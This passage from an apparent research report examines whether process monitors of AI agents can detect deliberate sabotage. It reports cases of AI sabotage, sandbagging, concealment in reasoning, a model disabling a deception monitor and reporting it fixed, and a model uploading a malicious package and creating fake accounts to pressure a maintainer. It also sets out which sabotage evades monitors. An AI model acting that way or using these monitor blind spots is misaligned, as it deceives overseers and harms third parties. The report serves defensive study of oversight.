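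Other results suggest that the agent did learn to recognise repeats. Repeats fell from 22.3% to 4.1% of steps 5 to 9, so shorter runs don't explain the whole improvement. The agent's remaining repeats were also more often useful, with 69.8% of repeated calls returning something new, up from 29.9% before training. On the 164 tasks where it now averaged four steps or fewer, it solved 30.1%, the same share as before, in 2.7 steps instead of 13.0, so many of the steps it dropped had apparently been useless.

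*AgentLTL* tests the same objection with rules about procedure. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on 300 short tasks. Compliance with the rules made up half of the reward, a correct final answer a quarter, and similarity to a correct run a quarter. They then tested the model on 39 tasks with two patterns it had not seen in training. Correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%, and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. When they gave the tools unfamiliar names, correct answers rose from 23.1% to 61.5%, an improvement that a model would not have shown if it had merely memorised sequences of tool names.

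The researchers argue that the rise in all three parts of the reward rules out gaming. But the training rewarded all three, so all three should rise together. A proper test would be to reward compliance alone and check whether the answers still improve.

Some held-out results also got worse after training. On one pattern with nested loops, the trained model solved one of seven tasks, compared with six before training, and compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560. According to the researchers, the original model had satisfied the rules with very short runs that never ran the inner loop, while the trained model attempted the loop and got it wrong. In that case, the rules had been too weak to detect that the model was already skipping work before training, and training didn't teach it to game them. On another pattern, compliance fell from 0.707 to 0.505 while correct answers hardly rose.

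Training on an alarm also makes the alarm less useful as evidence, because the agent has learned to produce a low loop rate. A developer has to judge the trained agent by a result that the training didn't reward. Chen and colleagues never used task success in training, so it is a fair test. Task success rose by about seven points for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and by less than one point for Qwen3-8B.

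## Would the same signals catch deliberate sabotage?

Developers built most of the monitors described so far for agents that try to do their task and fail. An agent commits sabotage if it deliberately fails the task or produces a flawed result while appearing to do the work. Suppose two agents are repairing the February function, and each submits its last edit without testing it. One forgot the test, while the other knew the edit was wrong and skipped the test so that nobody would notice. Both trajectories contain the same calls and observations.

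The argument that a monitor can't tell these agents apart has three premises:

1. The monitor's verdict depends only on the recorded events.
2. An honest omission and a deliberate one can leave the same recorded events.
3. The monitor gives the same verdict whenever it reads the same record.

If all three hold, the monitor can detect that the test is missing, but not whether the agent skipped it on purpose. The same goes for loops, since a confused agent and one deliberately wasting the budget can both rerun a failing command forty times.

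The premise that the same record gets the same verdict is hard to dispute. A fixed rule guarantees it, and although a language model's verdicts may vary from one reading to the next, a motive that left no trace in the record can't affect them. The other two premises hold for some monitors and some runs, but not all.

### Is a skipped check any evidence of sabotage?

A saboteur and an honest agent can leave the same record, but one may do so more often than the other. If saboteurs skip checks more often than honest agents do, a skipped check is some evidence of sabotage. Its likelihood ratio is the rate of skipped checks in sabotage runs divided by the rate in honest runs.

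Suppose that one run in 1,000 is sabotage, that saboteurs omit the final test half the time, and that honest agents omit it 5% of the time. A missing final test then raises the probability of sabotage from 0.1% to only about 1%. A skipped check could even be slight evidence of honesty, because a saboteur that wants to look diligent may skip fewer checks than a careless honest agent.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) analysed more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X and identified 698 incidents related to scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of developers or users. Because the same act can reflect either a misaligned strategy or incapacity, the researchers told their classifier to assume ordinary error by default. This avoids many false accusations, but the classifier will count well-disguised sabotage as error.

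An agent that skipped a test has to run it whether the omission was honest or deliberate, so the motive hardly matters for the current run. The motive matters much more for the agent's other work, because a developer who finds sabotage has to review everything the agent has touched, not just fix one submission as they could after an honest omission.

### What the agent's reasoning adds

A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning has more evidence than one that sees only the events. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitors can check this text for intent to misbehave, though they call the method imperfect and possibly fragile.

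Kirk, Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had four Claude models act as research agents inside an AI company (*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*). None of the models sabotaged the research unprompted. The team then gave each model the opening of a run in which another model had begun a sabotage attempt. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the attempt in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

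According to AISI's summary of the study, when the earlier history contained reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview carried on with it, the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as benign in 65% of cases. The share was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A monitor that saw only the actions and the final report would have missed this reasoning. The models could also tell these scenarios from real use when asked, so their behaviour in practice may differ.

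Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence than incriminating reasoning. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. A model may also not need to write its reasoning down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Deciding to leave out a test takes far less thought than solving such problems.

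*Telling FIBS* (2026) looks for intent inside the model instead. After every tool call, the researchers ask the agent a follow-up question, and a probe reads the model's internal activity as it answers. They tested this on honest runs and on runs where they had told the agent to complete a hidden side task. They report that the probes detect sabotage effectively, including deception that the model never puts into words. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that use agents don't have. An agent told to misbehave may also differ internally from one that chooses to.

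### Patterns across many runs

Two runs can look the same even if the agents that produced them have different habits. Suppose an agent skips the final test in 10 of 200 ordinary tasks, but in 40 of 200 tasks that would help replace it with a newer model. Chance would almost never produce such a gap. The cause could still be innocent, since the tests in the second group might be slower or harder to run. The two groups therefore have to be closely matched before the gap can be evidence of motive.

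In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to conceal it, and compared them with two benign versions. A language-model judge found subtle, possibly deliberate flaws even in the benign models' work. On most tests outside Anthropic's work, the saboteurs produced no more of these flaws than the benign models did. They produced more on tasks related to Anthropic, so an auditor who had sampled only other tasks could easily have missed the difference.

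The team then ran a blind audit. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He identified all five correctly, assigning a probability of sabotage above 97% to each saboteur and below 50% to each benign model.

The automated agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had scored individual transcripts accurately, but averaging over thousands of them, many somewhat erratic, hid the few damning ones. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Averages are a poor way to look for rare sabotage, especially in a model that often behaves oddly for other reasons.

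These models were easier to catch than a saboteur that hides its aims would be. One wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". In another transcript, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It emptied the lists of patterns that the monitor used to recognise deception and attempts to avoid shutdown, then reported that the service was fixed. The model followed an ordinary sequence of steps, finding the error, editing two functions and reporting the result. A rule about untested edits might have flagged the missing test, but only the content of the edits showed that the model had disabled the monitor.

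Patterns across answers can also suggest that a model is underperforming on purpose. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions and found that a model told to underperform tended to pick answers in certain positions. The paper warns against using this signal alone, and the signal doesn't carry over to an agent's open-ended work, which has no answer positions.

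### Between honest error and sabotage

Some harmful runs fit neither description. In the security exercises where Claude models broke into real outside systems, Claude Mythos 5 was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Over almost 1,900 actions, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. One of the 15 systems that installed the package leaked login details, which the model then used to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that all this was a simulation.

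Anthropic at first took these statements largely at face value and later said it should not have. In a fuller assessment in September 2026, it described the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task.

Much of the evidence came from experiments rather than from the log. The researchers showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions.

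They also restarted the run just before the model committed to uploading the package and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting on an honest mistake, correcting it should have changed what the model did. Yet telling the model plainly that the system was live on the public internet stopped every attempt to upload the package by the original route, so the model doesn't look like a determined saboteur either.

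A developer could test a skipped check in the same way, by restarting the agent from just before it submitted and pointing out that the last edit is untested. If the agent submits anyway, forgetfulness is no longer a good explanation. If it tests the edit, the developer still can't tell whether it had forgotten or had skipped the check deliberately, because a saboteur might also comply once someone has noticed the omission.

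A monitor that tracks events doesn't have to determine the model's motive in such a case. A rule against publishing packages would have flagged the upload whatever the model believed. A stall detector might have raised an alarm during the hundreds of actions the model spent looking for an email provider and a phone number, but only because the model seemed stuck. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the incident because it read the model's reasoning and treated the claim that this was a simulation as true.

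Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) also used targeted experiments to look for causes of misbehavior. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of their simulated runs, and "overeagerness" to play a role or reach a goal explained many cases. Making the environments more realistic and removing nudges to misbehave tended to bring sabotage close to zero.

### What different kinds of sabotage leave in the record

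How much a process monitor can do depends on what the sabotage changes in the trajectory.

| Sabotage | February example | What the record contains | Can a process monitor flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting a required check | The agent submits its last edit untested | No test after the edit | Yes, with a rule about the order of events |
| Withholding effort | The agent reads unrelated files and tries weak repairs until its budget runs out | Slow progress, perhaps some repetition | Partly, as a loop or stall |
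| Making a flawed choice within a correct procedure | The agent treats every fourth year as a leap year, including 1900, and tests only 2024 | Every required step, with a passing test | No |

A rule catches deliberate and accidental omissions equally well because it checks only whether the required event occurred. It therefore doesn't need a statistical model of how saboteurs behave.

Withheld effort is harder to establish. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that underperformance is relative to what a model can do, which may be unknown. Honest agents also leave work unfinished. All four models that Kirk and colleagues tested sometimes completed only part of a task, although none of them sabotaged it. Honest agents often keep working long after a run can no longer succeed, so a deliberately slow run would hardly stand out. Earlier runs of the same task would show how long the agent normally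 takes, but many tasks have none.

A process rule can't detect a flawed choice made within a correct procedure. The test of 2024 in the table even meets the stricter standard for an informative check, since it fails on the old code and passes on the new. A reviewer has to know that 1900 was not a leap year to catch the flaw.

Auditing Sabotage Bench, a benchmark from April 2026, measures how well reviewers find such flaws in machine-learning research. It contains nine research codebases, each with an honest version and one or two sabotaged versions that reverse the main finding. One codebase reproduces an experiment in which a preference for owls passes from one model to another through sequences of numbers. The sabotaged version includes every step of the experiment, but it uses different animals and 1,000 training examples instead of 10,000, and the effect disappears.

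An auditor receives a paper and its code, which have a 50% chance of having been sabotaged. The auditor then estimates the probability of sabotage and lists up to five possible fixes. Human auditors in the study had two hours and the help of a language model.

| Auditor | AUROC | First fix correct | One of five fixes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People assisted by a language model | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

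When the flaw was an error in code or mathematics, Gemini's five suggestions nearly always included the right fix. Flawed design choices were much harder, and for four of them, every auditor's five suggestions included the right fix less than 20% of the time. The benchmark's creators think the hardest flaws are omissions, in which the research never mentions a crucial design choice. A developer can guard against skipped tests by writing a rule in advance that requires them, but only someone who understands the experiment will notice that an important design choice is missing.

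Honest research code also contains bugs and odd decisions, which made Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors too suspicious, and most of their estimates were above 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 erred in the other direction and usually gave estimates below 50%, even when it had proposed the correct fix. Auditors often found it easier to spot something strange than to decide whether it was deliberate. This is the same problem of identical records, but in finished code.

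The benchmark is small and tests reviews of finished code, not trajectories. A trajectory could add evidence. If an agent had run the owl experiment with 10,000 examples, seen the effect and then submitted the version with 1,000, the log would contain both runs. Honest researchers also try several settings, but a reviewer could ask why the agent reported only one.

### Why recall on honest failures doesn't carry over

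A monitor's recall is an average over the kinds of failure in the test set,

R = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ,

where qₖ is the share of failures of kind k and rₖ is the monitor's recall on that kind. Honest agents don't choose their failures to suit the monitor. A saboteur can choose, so its runs may consist entirely of the kind with the lowest rₖ.

Dubey's statistical monitor detected 31% of the unsafe runs in ATBench, but its detection rate varied widely by type of failure. It caught 51% of the runs in which the agent used excessive privileges, 47% of those in which the agent trusted a tool's output without checking it, and only 4% of those with inaccurate information. If an agent did harm only through false statements, the monitor's recall would fall from 31% to about 4%, which is below the 5% of healthy runs that such a monitor is set to flag.

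An agent that wants its flawed work to pass as normal has a reason to run the expected tests and avoid obvious loops, even if it doesn't know about the monitor. According to 凤凰网, AISI found in its tests that recent models get past action-only monitors more often than earlier models did.

Research on agents hijacked by prompt injection gives another reason for caution. The harm in these cases is deliberate, although an attacker plans it, not the agent. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors on features such as the tools used, the length of the run and the order of calls. None of the detectors trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another (AUROC 0.47 to 0.52), although one reached 0.996 when trained and tested within the second benchmark. They performed this poorly across benchmarks even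 though the attackers hadn't adapted to them. Of the eleven earlier evaluations the team examined, only one included attackers who adapted to the detectors.

A language model that compared each action with the user's request did much better, with an AUROC of 0.930 on the second benchmark, without training on either benchmark. Checking actions against the request evidently works better in new settings than checking them against a learned model of normal behaviour.

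No published study appears to have tested loop or skipped-check signals on runs with labelled sabotage. In the closest work, Nagarajan and colleagues used 150 benign runs from SHADE-Arena and 150 in which the agent completed a hidden side task. Giving a language model only a list of events, extracted by fixed rules, worked fairly well for policies that forbid a single action (AUROC 0.802) but much worse for policies that combine several facts (0.624). The best method for detecting the covert sabotage itself was to have their largest model, with 31 billion parameters, read the whole trajectory.

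Even SHADE-Arena would test only some of the signals, because a hidden side task usually adds actions to the run, such as sending an extra email. An agent that sabotages its main task may add no actions and simply omit one it should have taken. A proper test would compare honest and sabotaged runs of the same coding tasks, with equally bad results, to see whether loops and skipped checks are more common in the sabotaged runs.

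### Required checks and independent reruns

A process rule can limit what a saboteur can do, even though it can't detect a motive. If the software accepts a submission only after that exact version passes a test, the agent can't break the function and skip the test, so it has to find a flaw that the test doesn't detect. Each additional required check rules out more flaws, and a failed attempt leaves a failed test in the log.

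Someone other than the agent can also rerun the work and examine its content. The separately written tests in Sion and April's study detected 95.4% of planted faults. Dubey's check of totals caught all 26 made-up figures in runs designed to provoke them. Neither method depends on why the agent got something wrong.

These rates have the same weakness as recall on honest failures, because neither test involved an agent that was looking for a flaw the check would miss. It helps if the agent can't predict the check. Suppose a reviewer reruns a randomly chosen share q of an agent's results, and each rerun exposes any result that the agent has falsified. The chance that k falsified results all escape is

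(1 − q)ᵏ.

With q at 10%, an agent that falsifies one result escapes detection 90% of the time, and one that falsifies twenty escapes 12% of the time. Random reruns therefore usually expose an agent that falsifies many results but miss a single one, so a result that much else depends on should always be rerun.

A reviewer who reruns an experiment also has to know what to look for. In the owl experiment, repeating the sabotaged code would reproduce the false result. The reviewer would have to vary the number of training examples, and would do so only if they suspected it mattered.

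### Monitors need records that the agent can't alter

All of these methods depend on an accurate log. An honest agent may leave gaps by accident, but a saboteur has a reason to leave them deliberately. The software that executes the tool calls should therefore write the log and keep it where the agent cannot alter it.

Summaries of the log need similar care. Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test their ledgers on agents that try to keep evidence out of them, and they advise organisations to retain the original trajectories.

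An agent could use a fake account to satisfy a rule that requires a second person's approval, unless the log ties each account to someone whose identity has been verified by other means. During a security test in July 2026, separate from the incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI (2026) found that the model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code.
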